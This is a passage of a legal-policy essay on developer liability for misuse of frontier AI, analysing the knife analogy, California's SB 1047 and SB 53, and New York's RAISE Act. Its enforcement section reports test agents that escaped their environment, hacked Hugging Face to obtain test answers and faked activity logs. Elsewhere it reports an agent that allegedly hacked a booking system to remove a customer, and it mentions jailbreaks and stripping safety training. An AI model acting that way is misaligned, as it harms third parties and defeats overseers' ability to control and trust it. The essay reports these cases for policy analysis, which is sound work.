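Ng proposed regulating applications, meaning "specific implementations of technologies designed to meet particular customer needs". He argued that regulators should examine the blender, because they cannot tell whether it is safe by examining its motor. Howard likewise wanted rules for high-risk uses such as healthcare and criminal justice. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* accuses some of the bill's critics of making false claims, but it treats the dispute over regulating applications as a genuine disagreement.

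The motor comparison has some support in existing law. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), which Ramakrishnan cites, the California Supreme Court protected makers of non-defective component parts from liability for the products that other companies put them in. The court doubted that these makers could insure against the hazards of every such product. By the same reasoning, if a university carelessly fine-tunes a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases and harms a patient, the university should pay and the developer probably should not.

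Third-party misuse usually has no equivalent of the university or the blender company. The person who uses the model to help make a weapon is a criminal, and making a nerve agent is already illegal. No regulator can inspect that use in advance. A rule about uses therefore adds little to the criminal law in the cases SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

Ng's definition also covers more than Ng seems to have intended. ChatGPT is a specific product that a company designed to meet customers' needs, so it counts as an application, and regulators could ask whether it is safe without departing from Ng's principle. The principle is a stronger objection to duties on a bare model that others will build on. SB 1047 imposed such duties, since its core obligations fell on the model's developer whatever product the model went into.

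### What a developer can control

Sacks doubted that a developer is "in a position to know exactly how their product is being used". A knife maker isn't in that position, but a company that hosts a model on its own computers receives every request and produces every answer. It can monitor conversations, change the model's behavior and suspend accounts. OpenAI closed Jesse Van Rootselaar's account eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and the lawsuits are about whether it should have done more.

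Sacks is right that developers can't know exactly how people will use their chatbots. Hundreds of millions of people use them, and a request for a piece of code may look the same whether it comes from a student or a thief. But negligence law doesn't require exact knowledge. In *Scurry*, for example, the housing authority didn't know which intruder would come through the unlocked door.

Developers of open-weight models stand between the two. Once they publish the weights, they are in nearly the same position as a knife maker, but before that they have far more choice. For example, they can give the weights to trusted researchers and offer the public only a hosted version, which Ramakrishnan calls structured release. Anthropic used a form of this in 2026 for a hosted model, giving access to certain parties, including custodians of critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. Deciding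 who gets a dangerous product, and when, is much more like selling explosives than selling kitchen knives.

### What the tool adds

A knife gives an attacker almost nothing new. If one maker refused to sell to him, he would use a knife he already had. A money launderer without Excel would likewise use another spreadsheet program.

The frontier safety laws target help that is harder to get. SB 1047 had an exclusion for public information, and SB 53 has a similar one. The knife analogy therefore fits an engineered pathogen badly, but it fits the Florida State shooting fairly well if OpenAI is right that the gunman could have found his answers elsewhere.

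Many capabilities fall in between. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack critical infrastructure largely by itself, one that finds flaws in sophisticated software, and one that finds flaws only in simple software. No sharp conceptual line separates them. They differ in how much serious harm one should expect from their release, and courts are used to weighing such differences in negligence cases.

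The comparison may also become more accurate with time. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in April 2026 that open models from China would match the hacking abilities of the company's newest model within a year and a half. If he is right, an attacker whom one company turns away could download a rival's model, just as he could find a kitchen knife elsewhere. The availability of such alternatives would help a developer contest factual cause in a negligence suit. It would have helped less under SB 1047, whose exclusion did not cover information available only from other covered models.

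Knives and frontier AI also differ in the scale of harm they can cause. A knife attacker has to get within arm's reach of each victim, whereas SB 1047 addressed critical harms. Marcus complained that Ng would have left society to pay even for half a billion dollars of damage.

### The criminal's free choice

The user who plans a massacre is more to blame than the company whose model answered the user's questions. But the analogy works only if the user's choice leaves no one else responsible, an idea that negligence law has largely abandoned for foreseeable crimes. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) adds that liability "is not a yes-or-no question", since several companies can share it.

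Even a knife seller can't always escape blame by pointing to the customer's free choice. If a customer says he is going to stab his brother and asks which blade would be best, a shopkeeper who recommends one and sells it to him has a poor defense. Most knife buyers say nothing like this, but people often tell a chatbot a good deal about what they are planning.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, made an extreme version of this comparison in April 2026, when he announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the Florida State shooting. He said that if a person had been at the other end of the screen, prosecutors would be "charging them with murder" (reported by De Vynck). This goes too far in the other direction, because a human adviser would ordinarily be an accomplice only if he knew of the plan and meant to help. Much therefore depends on what the gunman's messages revealed.

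The analogy also fits AI agents poorly because, unlike knives, they carry out tasks on a user's behalf and can take steps the user didn't choose. In Australia, according to Axios, a user asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. He may never have chosen to break the law, which makes this different from third-party misuse in the usual sense.

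### What makers of ordinary products already owe

The analogy also makes the law of ordinary products sound more lenient than it is. According to Lawfare, American courts had responded to mass production by the middle of the 20th century by developing strict products liability, under which a manufacturer could be liable for a defective product even if it had taken all reasonable care. Manufacturers must also allow for foreseeable misuse. Car makers, for example, have to consider crashes even though cars aren't meant to be crashed.

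Knife makers are rarely liable for stabbings because a sharp edge is not a defect, and no one can design a blade that cuts meat but not people. AI developers can train a model to explain how viruses spread but refuse, at least most of the time, to help make a weapon. To use the knife makers' defense, they would have to show that they also can't prevent the harmful use without losing the legitimate one.

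Supporters of regulation also use a tool analogy. TechSpective's *Prudent Guardrails for the AI Race* (2025), an article about New York's RAISE Act, called AI a power tool and asked whether we are willing to "bolt on the guard" before using it. This analogy is imperfect too, because a saw's guard protects a user who wants to avoid injury, while a model's safeguards have to work against a user who is trying to defeat them.

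Defenders of the knife analogy can cite the rules for retailers. According to a comment in the Third Restatement, which Ramakrishnan quotes, shops that sell cars and guns can somewhat foresee that some buyers will misuse them, but it is "troublesome" simply to let juries decide whether a shop should have screened its customers. It says judges should first decide, as a matter of public policy, whether the shop owed any duty. Judges have ruled, for example, that car dealers need not find out whether customers have valid licenses. A judge could similarly rule that a developer has no duty to screen users of a model that writes efficient emails, some of which carry malware, but that ruling would be much harder to make for a model that designs pathogens.

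### The comparison with gun makers

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most civil suits against gun makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. It allows some suits, including those against sellers who negligently supply a gun to someone likely to misuse it and companies that cause harm by knowingly breaking laws on gun sales or marketing. It also allows some suits over design defects, but not when the shooting was a deliberate crime.

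This is the best precedent for protecting the maker of a dangerous tool, but there are others. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) lists COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches, cell phone towers and social media among the technologies that have benefited from liability waivers. Such protection reflects a political judgment about a particular industry and doesn't follow simply from the industry making tools. Congress would be making that judgment about AI developers if it passed the pending RISE Act.

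The gun industry is also a poor precedent for leaving suppliers unregulated, because federal law requires gun dealers to have licenses and run background checks on buyers. Congress limited the lawsuits but kept these duties before a sale. A legislature that did the same for AI might well require developers to test their models and control access to them.

### Open release, weak safeguards and unforeseen uses

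One of the best arguments against developer liability, which doesn't depend on the knife analogy, is that safeguards fail. Ng wrote that there was no known way to stop people from fine-tuning an open model to remove its safety training, and that even hosted models could be jailbroken with prompts that bypass their rules. De Vynck reported in July 2026 that persistent users could still get past safeguards. Android Central's *California's bizarre proposed AI regulations would make things worse, not better* concluded that when users sidestep a company's guidelines, "those people need to be held responsible".

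This objection isn't very convincing for hosted models, because a duty of reasonable care doesn't require a safeguard that nobody can defeat. It is serious for open weights. If anyone can cheaply remove a model's refusals, keeping the weights private may be the only effective precaution against a seriously dangerous ability, in which case a duty of care would in practice forbid publishing them.

Whether that is a good result depends on what the public loses. Open weights let independent researchers study how models work, and they reduce the power of a few large companies. In cybersecurity they might help defenders more than attackers, although Ramakrishnan treats this as an unsettled empirical question. A reasonable-care standard at least lets a court consider these benefits, though the court may weigh them wrongly.

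Opponents also argue that vague duties will deter developers from publishing safe models. Ng complained in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that SB 1047's requirements were unclear. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes the Foundation for American Innovation on the bill's "chillingly vague enforcement regime". Alliance for the Future's *The Wrong Fix* predicted that New York's RAISE Act would lead developers to restrict access to their work, and that researchers and small organizations would be least able to bear the legal risk.

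Marcus replied that Ng had not identified which requirement would stifle anyone, and that companies spending $100 million on a training run could afford some paperwork and tests. This answers the complaint about compliance costs better than the one about uncertainty. Small organizations were outside SB 1047's thresholds, but many build on models large companies publish, so they would suffer if those companies became too cautious. Ramakrishnan, who favors negligence liability, accepts that litigation costs and mistaken verdicts could discourage beneficial releases, and suggests that judges should perhaps dismiss weak claims early.

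The remaining reply is about foresight. CalChamber's *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation* objected that developers would be liable for failing to block "any and all conceivable uses" that might do harm. A developer of a general-purpose model does have far more to anticipate than the maker of a self-driving system. But SB 1047 gave developers a short list of disasters to test for, and the objection is persuasive only for the last item, "other grave harms".

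### Blame, duty and causation

As a claim about blame, the knife analogy is sound, and none of the frontier safety laws conflicts with it.

The kitchen-knife analogy is much weaker as a claim about duty. A landlord whose broken lock lets in a murderer is far less to blame than the murderer, but still owes tenants a working lock. The analogy does show that some precautions are pointless. Making knife shops interview their customers would burden millions of cooks and prevent very few stabbings, and requiring AI developers to vet everyone who wants help with an email would make as little sense. This is a reason to limit developers' duties to dangerous capabilities and to precautions that work.

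The analogy's useful point about causation is that the attacker could easily have used something else. SB 1047 already allowed for this in its exclusions for public information and for combined software. Neither exclusion depended on whether a criminal had freely chosen to attack.

The idea that a criminal's choice is enough to clear the developer remains influential, including among some people who say they favor liability. In September 2026, Marcus noted in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* that Sacks had promoted an interview in which Joe Lonsdale attacked regulation and said AI companies should be liable for the damage they cause. Sacks can consistently agree with Lonsdale and stand by the Excel comparison only if a company never "causes" the damage a criminal does with its product. Courts in California and New York do not accept that as a general rule.

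## California's SB 53: misuse in a disclosure law

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It is much milder than SB 1047, which would have imposed a duty to prevent disasters and banned unreasonably risky releases. SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish a plan for managing the risk of disaster and follow it, and requires all frontier developers to report certain incidents to the state. The plan can be strict or lenient, and the law does not prohibit releasing a dangerous model.

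AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text, which never uses the word "misuse". The legislature does warn, in finding (j) of the act's opening section, that advanced AI systems might "pose catastrophic risks from both malicious uses and malfunctions" unless companies develop them with diligence and reasonable precaution. Finding (p) adds that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The findings impose no duties themselves, although a plaintiff might cite them in a private suit. A developer's duties regarding misuse depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk".

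### From the veto to the signing

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, which published its final report in June 2025. The report's main finding on misuse was that, since the group's March draft, evidence had grown that AI models add to the risk of novices making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Wiener quoted this finding in a press release on the California State Senate website.

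The group also recommended that legislators focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a September 11 hearing, presents the bill's definition of catastrophic risk as a response to that advice. The committee wrote that a search engine might lead someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, but that a frontier model can synthesize the information and guide the user through making a new pathogen.

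Legislators narrowed the bill over the summer to meet its opponents' concerns. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also rewrote the definitions, which affected the bill's treatment of misuse more than any of these other changes.

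### The definition of catastrophic risk

Under § 22757.11(c), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model "will materially contribute" to a very large harm. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of these things:

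- provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 does not specify who must be able to foresee the risk. A court would probably ask what a reasonable developer could have foreseen, because otherwise a company could reduce its duties by not looking for risks. "Material" presumably excludes remote or trivial risks, but the act sets no probability threshold. A sensible reading would consider severity as well as likelihood, since a one in ten thousand chance of an attack that kills a million people amounts to a hundred expected deaths.

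Deaths and serious injuries count together, so a gas attack that killed five people and seriously injured 46 would pass the threshold. The $1 billion figure is twice the one in SB 1047, and a fall in a company's share price does not count towards it.

The "single incident" requirement is stricter than it looks. An earlier draft, described in the Assembly committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", with a threshold of 100 people. Suppose a poisoner uses a model's help to make a nerve agent and kills eight people in each of ten cities over a year. The 80 deaths come from one scheme, but a developer would argue that they come from ten incidents, each too small to count. The state could reply that making the agent was the single incident, but the deletion of "scheme, or course of conduct" favors the developer.

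### What "materially contribute" might mean

SB 1047 covered harms that a model "caused or materially enabled". SB 53 instead links the harm to the developer's own activity, which includes storing a model that criminals then steal.

SB 53 does not define "materially contribute", but the phrase cannot require the developer or its model to be the sole or main cause. The weapons category covers models that merely help someone else make or release a weapon, and that person will nearly always be the main cause, so a stricter reading would exclude almost every case in the category.

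At least three readings remain plausible. Under a but-for test, the developer's activity contributes only if the harm would not have happened without it. Under the common law's substantial factor test, the contribution must be more than negligible or theoretical. On the loosest reading, the developer's activity contributes if it actually increased the risk, even if nobody can show that a particular attack depended on it.

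Suppose a group of extremists has a 20 percent chance of producing a nerve agent alone and a 30 percent chance with a model's help. Of every 30 groups that succeed with the model, about 20 would have succeeded anyway. After any one attack, the model more likely than not made no difference, so the but-for test would not be met without better evidence about that group. California's version of the substantial factor test would usually lead to the same result because it ordinarily includes a but-for test. But the model raised the group's chance of success by half, which is a real increase in risk.

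Before the model's release, the three readings lead to nearly the same result. A developer that knew these figures could foresee that, of every 100 groups that tried, ten would succeed only because of its model. That is a foreseeable risk of contributing to mass deaths even under the but-for test. The choice of reading matters more after an attack, when the developer has to decide whether it must report what happened.

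The substantial factor reading seems the best of the three. "Contribute" is weaker than "cause", and if the drafters had wanted to cover only help that was nearly essential to attackers, they could have revived the language about harms "significantly more difficult to cause" that legislators had deleted from SB 1047. The loosest reading, which treats "contribute" as "increase the risk", would count the risk twice, since the definition already refers to a risk that the developer's activity will contribute to harm. Courts may have few chances to settle the matter, because a penalty under SB 53 does not depend on whether the developer caused any harm.

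### Human hackers and autonomous models

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model giving a terrorist expert help with a biological weapon, however closely the terrorist supervises the model, but not a cyberattack the model carries out under a hacker's supervision. The table compares how the three texts treat attacks that do enough damage to qualify.

| Use of the model | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, July 2025 draft (superseded) | SB 53 (enacted) |
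|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a person make a biological weapon | Covered if the help is material | Covered if the help is expert-level | Covered if the help is expert-level |
| Helping a person carry out a cyberattack | Covered if the target is critical infrastructure and the instructions are precise | Covered | Not covered |
| Carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight | Covered | Covered | Covered |
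| Helping a person commit a mass shooting | Possibly covered, as another grave harm | Not covered | Not covered |

The July draft included models able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The final text removed "assist" and covers only cyberattacks that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight. For the other listed crimes, the drafters replaced "limited human intervention" with the same stricter wording.

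If a criminal used a model to find flaws in hospitals' software and write malware, but picked the targets and launched each attack personally, the attacks probably wouldn't count, even if they did $2 billion of damage. If the criminal instead told an AI agent to attack hospitals and left it unsupervised, the same damage would probably count. The developer could still argue that the opening instruction was a meaningful human intervention. That argument is weak, because almost every agent acts on somebody's instructions. If an instruction were enough to exclude an attack, the category would cover little beyond models acting against their users' wishes, which the act deals with separately under evading control.

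SB 53 therefore requires developers to plan less for an attack as the human criminal does more of the work. For hacking and ordinary violence, this comes close to the kitchen-knife argument, because it treats the user's involvement as relieving the developer of responsibility. If a gunman killed 60 people with a chatbot's advice, the attack would fall outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk, whatever the chatbot had told him.

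It is hard to find a principled reason for leaving out assisted attacks. The Assembly committee noted that models can operate with little or no human prompting, which explains why the definition includes autonomous attacks. But the committee justified all the categories on the ground that such acts once required expert knowledge, and it observed that a model can write malware that once took a skilled computer scientist. That reasoning also applies to assisted attacks. The narrower wording was probably a concession, since the committee listed the "narrowing and refining" of definitions among the changes meant to answer opponents.

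Finding (j) is broader than the definition because it lists "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the catastrophic risks without requiring the model to act alone. A court would normally follow the definition, which is specific and operative, so the finding would not extend it to hacking that a person supervises.

### Publicly accessible information

SB 53 also excludes some risks that arise from public information. It drops SB 1047's reference to an ordinary person and requires that the information be publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model.

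The new wording largely settles the dispute over obscure virology papers. The exclusion does not apply if a model combines twenty papers into a working protocol that no one has published, because that information is not available elsewhere in a similar form. It also does not apply if a model uses a photograph of an experiment to explain why it failed.

In another respect the exclusion is wider than SB 1047's. Suppose a model gives a novice a complete protocol from a forgotten doctoral thesis that only a specialist would know to look for. Finding the thesis may be exactly the help the attacker needed. Under SB 53 the developer can still rely on the thesis, whereas under SB 1047 the Attorney General could have answered that an ordinary person would never have found it.

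A developer cannot cite a rival's chatbot as the public source, even if the rival's model is smaller and free to download. It is less clear whether a website counts as a public source when someone has posted a chatbot's answer there, since the website is not a foundation model but the information came from one.

The act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. The software exclusion adds little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution.

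### What a developer has to do about misuse

The fullest duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates. Each must write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework". It has to describe how the company

- sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
- applies safeguards based on those assessments;
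- reviews the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house;
- uses outside parties to check the risks and the safeguards;
- protects unreleased model weights from theft and tampering;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

For misuse, this mainly means testing whether a model gives expert-level help with weapons and deciding what to do if it does. The act sets no minimum standard for either step. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. The July draft would also have required a company that released a model despite a catastrophic risk to explain its reasons.

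The duty to comply with the framework can still constrain a company that makes specific promises in it. If a company promises not to release any model that gives a novice useful help with nerve agents, then knowingly releases one, it breaks the law on the day of release, even if no criminal ever uses the model. But a company that promised only to "consider" the test results, and did so, has probably complied even if terrorists later use its model to kill thousands of people.

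This gives companies a reason to promise less. They can also weaken an existing promise if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The main restraints are publicity and a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban exempts statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

Industry groups including the California Chamber of Commerce wanted the bill to state that a developer's obligations do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. The enacted text contains no such limit. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for "modification", so an open-weight developer should consider what people might do after removing the model's refusals. But SB 53 also lacks SB 1047's rules on derivatives, and its framework requirements on securing weights apply only to unreleased weights. Companies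 can therefore largely decide for themselves how far to plan for altered copies.

### Reporting an attack

Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

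Two kinds of critical safety incident matter most for third-party misuse. One is unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if it results in death or bodily injury. A single injury is enough. The other is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which covers an attack with a weapon that the model helped to make. (The remaining two kinds concern loss of control and models that deceive their developers.)

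Both require that harm has already happened. The July draft made the theft of a model's weights reportable in itself. Under SB 53 as enacted, a company that discovers that criminals have copied its most dangerous model does not have to report the theft until they hurt someone with the model.

It is also uncertain how much harm a weapons attack must do before a developer has to report it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) treats the full threshold of 50 people or $1 billion as part of the reporting test. On that reading, a developer need not report a nerve agent attack that kills twelve people. This reading fits the words better, because the risk in question is the risk of a very large harm. But this part of the text gives no number of its own, so one could argue that any harm is enough once the risk begins to come true.

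The Assembly committee seems to have expected the 24-hour rule to cover more than it does. Its example of an incident that developers would have to report to law enforcement at once was the discovery that their model had helped develop a bioweapon. But the rule applies only to a critical safety incident, which in this case requires harm, and a weapon that nobody has released has not yet harmed anyone. The rule would apply to a pathogen that was already killing people and still spreading. Section 5(b) requires liberal construction, so a court might apply the rule to the committee's example, but it would have to read the harm requirement very loosely.

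The word "foreseeable" creates another gap. If a criminal uses a model in an unforeseeable way, the resulting deaths do not come from a "catastrophic risk" as the act defines it. The company could then argue that it had no duty to report them, even though the state would learn most from such attacks.

Under SB 53, a developer may not punish staff responsible for addressing critical safety risks for telling the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if no one has been hurt yet. This protection would not have covered the OpenAI employees who, according to the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, wanted to warn the Canadian police about the shooter, because one person with a gun is not a catastrophic risk under the act.

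### Penalties and enforcement

A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or if it makes a prohibited statement. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty section does not mention these developers.

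Because these violations do not require harm, the developer cannot use a criminal's later act as a defense to the penalty. The penalty does not compensate anyone, but a savings clause preserves whatever rights victims have under other law.

In February 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters that his office was building an AI accountability program (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). The first prominent test of the reporting rules came that summer, from OpenAI's own testing rather than from an outside criminal. The company was evaluating the hacking abilities of two of its models with some safeguards switched off. Agents running on them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test.

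At a hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the act.

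Arnold and Llerena had reached a more tentative view in July. The three kinds of incident that require actual harm did not apply, which left only deception of the developer. That category also requires a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which they thought would be the hardest element to satisfy. Outside investigators reported in late August, after the hearing, that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This makes deception easier to show but does not settle whether catastrophic risk materially increased.

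If a criminal had directed the same hack with the same model, the case for a report would have been even weaker. The attack would not have fit the cyberattack category because a human directed it, and the model would have been following its user's instructions rather than deceiving its developer.

OpenAI itself has since asked California to strengthen the act (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, also concludes that California must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Ziosi's dozen co-authors include Cuéllar, from Newsom's working group. Any fix may have to go beyond California, because New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident.

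Bonta opened a formal investigation of the hack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November. The office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports the allegation that this lack of safeguards led to the hack. The suit also calls OpenAI a "public nuisance", according to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is an old common-law claim that does not depend on SB 53, but deceptive claims about safety could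 also fall under the act's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk.

The public cannot easily find out whether developers have reported any misuse, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary each year. The Department of Technology must also recommend updates to the act by that date, but only to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its review will not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk", which excludes hackers who supervise their models.

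## New York's RAISE Act: the clause on intervening human actors

New York adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk in 2026, including its gap for hackers who supervise their models. Its legislators first dealt with third-party misuse more directly. The bill they introduced in March 2025 and the version they passed in June both had a clause about an "intervening human actor", meaning a person who inflicts the harm after the developer has done its part. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 has a similar clause. New York has since dropped the clause from the act, but it is the closest either state has come to writing its own rule on superseding cause into a frontier AI law.

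### The March 2025 wording

Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) as A6453 on March 5, 2025. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the same text as S6953, the New York State Senate's *RAISE Act* (2025), on March 27.

Much of the bill resembled SB 1047. It defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage, "caused or materially enabled by" a large developer's creation, use, storage or release of a frontier model. The harm had to result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting with limited human intervention and doing something that would be a serious crime if a human did it.

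Under the definition's last sentence, a harm inflicted by an intervening human actor counted as resulting from the developer's activities only if those activities made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the actor to inflict it.

The summer before, California legislators had deleted from SB 1047 a very similar test, which covered harms "significantly more difficult to cause" without a model. The New York wording was broader because it included the alternative "or more likely". A model that saved an expert chemist six months of work on a nerve agent would make the attack easier, even if the chemist was certain to succeed without it.

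The alternative also made it easier to prove that the test was met. For the extremists whose chance of producing a nerve agent rises from 20 to 30 percent with a model's help, the increase is surely substantial. Under the March wording, nobody would therefore have needed to show that a particular group would have failed without the model.

The sentence did not specify what to compare the model with. A chatbot makes a weapon easier to build for someone with no other resources, but perhaps not for someone with a search engine or a rival's chatbot. SB 1047 partly settled this with its exclusion for publicly accessible information. The New York bill had no such exclusion, so developers would have had to rely on the sentence about intervening actors. They could have argued that a model does not make an attack substantially easier by repeating a textbook the attacker could already read.

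### The June 2025 wording

The Senate printed an intermediate version, S6953-A, on June 3 and S6953-B on June 9, according to the timeline in PRIA's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*. Both houses passed S6953-B on June 12, the Senate by a vote of 58 to 1.

By then the sponsors had replaced the March test. Under S6953-B, printed as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), a harm that an intervening human actor inflicted counted only if it met three conditions:

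- the developer's activities were "a substantial factor in bringing about the harm";
- the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities;
- alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

The new wording favored developers, as did most of the other changes to the bill that spring. The sponsors removed annual outside audits, protections for employees who report dangers, and a ban on shifting liability by contract. Industry groups had complained that SB 1047 would make developers answer for other people's crimes, and the new conditions were probably an attempt to address the same complaint in New York. The conditions also used terms that judges already knew from negligence and product liability cases.

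The clause determined only when a harm did *not* count as a critical harm. An attack that met all three conditions could be a critical harm, but that alone did not mean the developer owed anyone money. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) wrote that developers "could be held responsible" for an intervening actor's harm if the conditions were met, which is easy to misread on this point.

The clause mattered mostly for weapons, because the sponsors had changed "limited human intervention" to "no meaningful human intervention" for crimes by the model itself. If a hacker directed a model through each stage of an attack on a power grid, the attack already fell outside the definition without the clause. The clause might still have applied when someone gave an AI agent a criminal goal and left it to work alone.

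### A substantial factor

The substantial factor condition added little to what a negligence plaintiff must already prove. New York's highest court applied nearly the same test in *Derdiarian*, the case of the driver who crashed into a street excavation. It asked whether the contractor's negligence was "a substantial cause of the events which produced the injury".

The June wording was still a real change from March because it referred to the harm that actually happened. A harm that met the March test could therefore have failed the June one. In the extremists' case, the developer could have argued that its model probably made no difference to that group.

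The condition also overlapped with "materially enabled", which was still in the main definition. Courts try not to treat statutory words as redundant, so a developer could have argued that "substantial factor" required more than material enablement. More likely, the sponsors added "substantial factor" because it was a familiar legal test and "materially enabled" was undefined.

### A probable consequence

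The word "probable" could have narrowed the bill far more. Under *Derdiarian*, an intervening act need only be a normal or foreseeable consequence of the defendant's negligence, not a likely one. Most broken locks never lead to a murder, so the housing authority in *Scurry* would have won if the law had required murder to be a probable consequence, meaning more likely than not.

For AI, that literal reading would have excluded most of the disasters the bill was meant to prevent. Any reasonable developer would take seriously a small chance of an attack that kills a million people, but such an attack is not probable. Because the clause was part of the definition of critical harm, it also limited the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. On the literal reading, a developer could have released a model that was fairly unlikely to help cause a catastrophe, no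 matter how large the catastrophe.

The Attorney General would have had two answers. One was that "probable" added almost nothing to "reasonably foreseeable". Lawyers have long described the harms a negligent person is liable for as the "natural and probable consequences" of the negligence, and courts have often used that phrase to mean little more than what a reasonable person would anticipate.

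The other answer relies on the number of people who have access to a popular model. Suppose that 100 people want to build a chemical weapon, and that each independently has a 1 percent chance of getting useful help from the model and acting on it. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 63 percent. Misuse by somebody is then a probable consequence of the release, even though any given person is very unlikely to misuse the model.

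A developer would have replied that the clause referred to "the intervening human actor's conduct", meaning that of the person who carried out the attack. California's instruction on criminal acts avoids this dispute by referring to a *type* of act. The New York clause lacked that wording, but *Derdiarian* does not require a defendant to have foreseen the precise manner of an accident, and a court would probably have taken the same approach here. It would probably also have rejected the literal reading of "probable", since that reading defeats the purpose of the act. But neither outcome was certain. The sponsors could have stopped at "reasonably foreseeable", and a developer would have argued that the extra words must mean something.

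### Preventable by design, security or protocol

The preventability condition resembles the test for defective design in product liability. In *Voss v. Black & Decker* (1983), a case about a circular saw, the New York Court of Appeals held that the plaintiff had to show that a safer design was feasible. The test in the Third Restatement is similarly whether a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the danger. In both settings, the word "reasonable" makes cost and usefulness relevant. A filter that stopped every question about nerve agents but also every question about pesticides might not be a reasonable precaution.

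The clause went further than design law in two respects. It covered security measures and safety protocols as well as design, so the Attorney General could have pointed to poor monitoring of accounts or a badly guarded server. It also required only that a precaution would have *mitigated* the attack. One that would have reduced the deaths from 400 to 300 might have counted, even though 300 deaths is still a critical harm.

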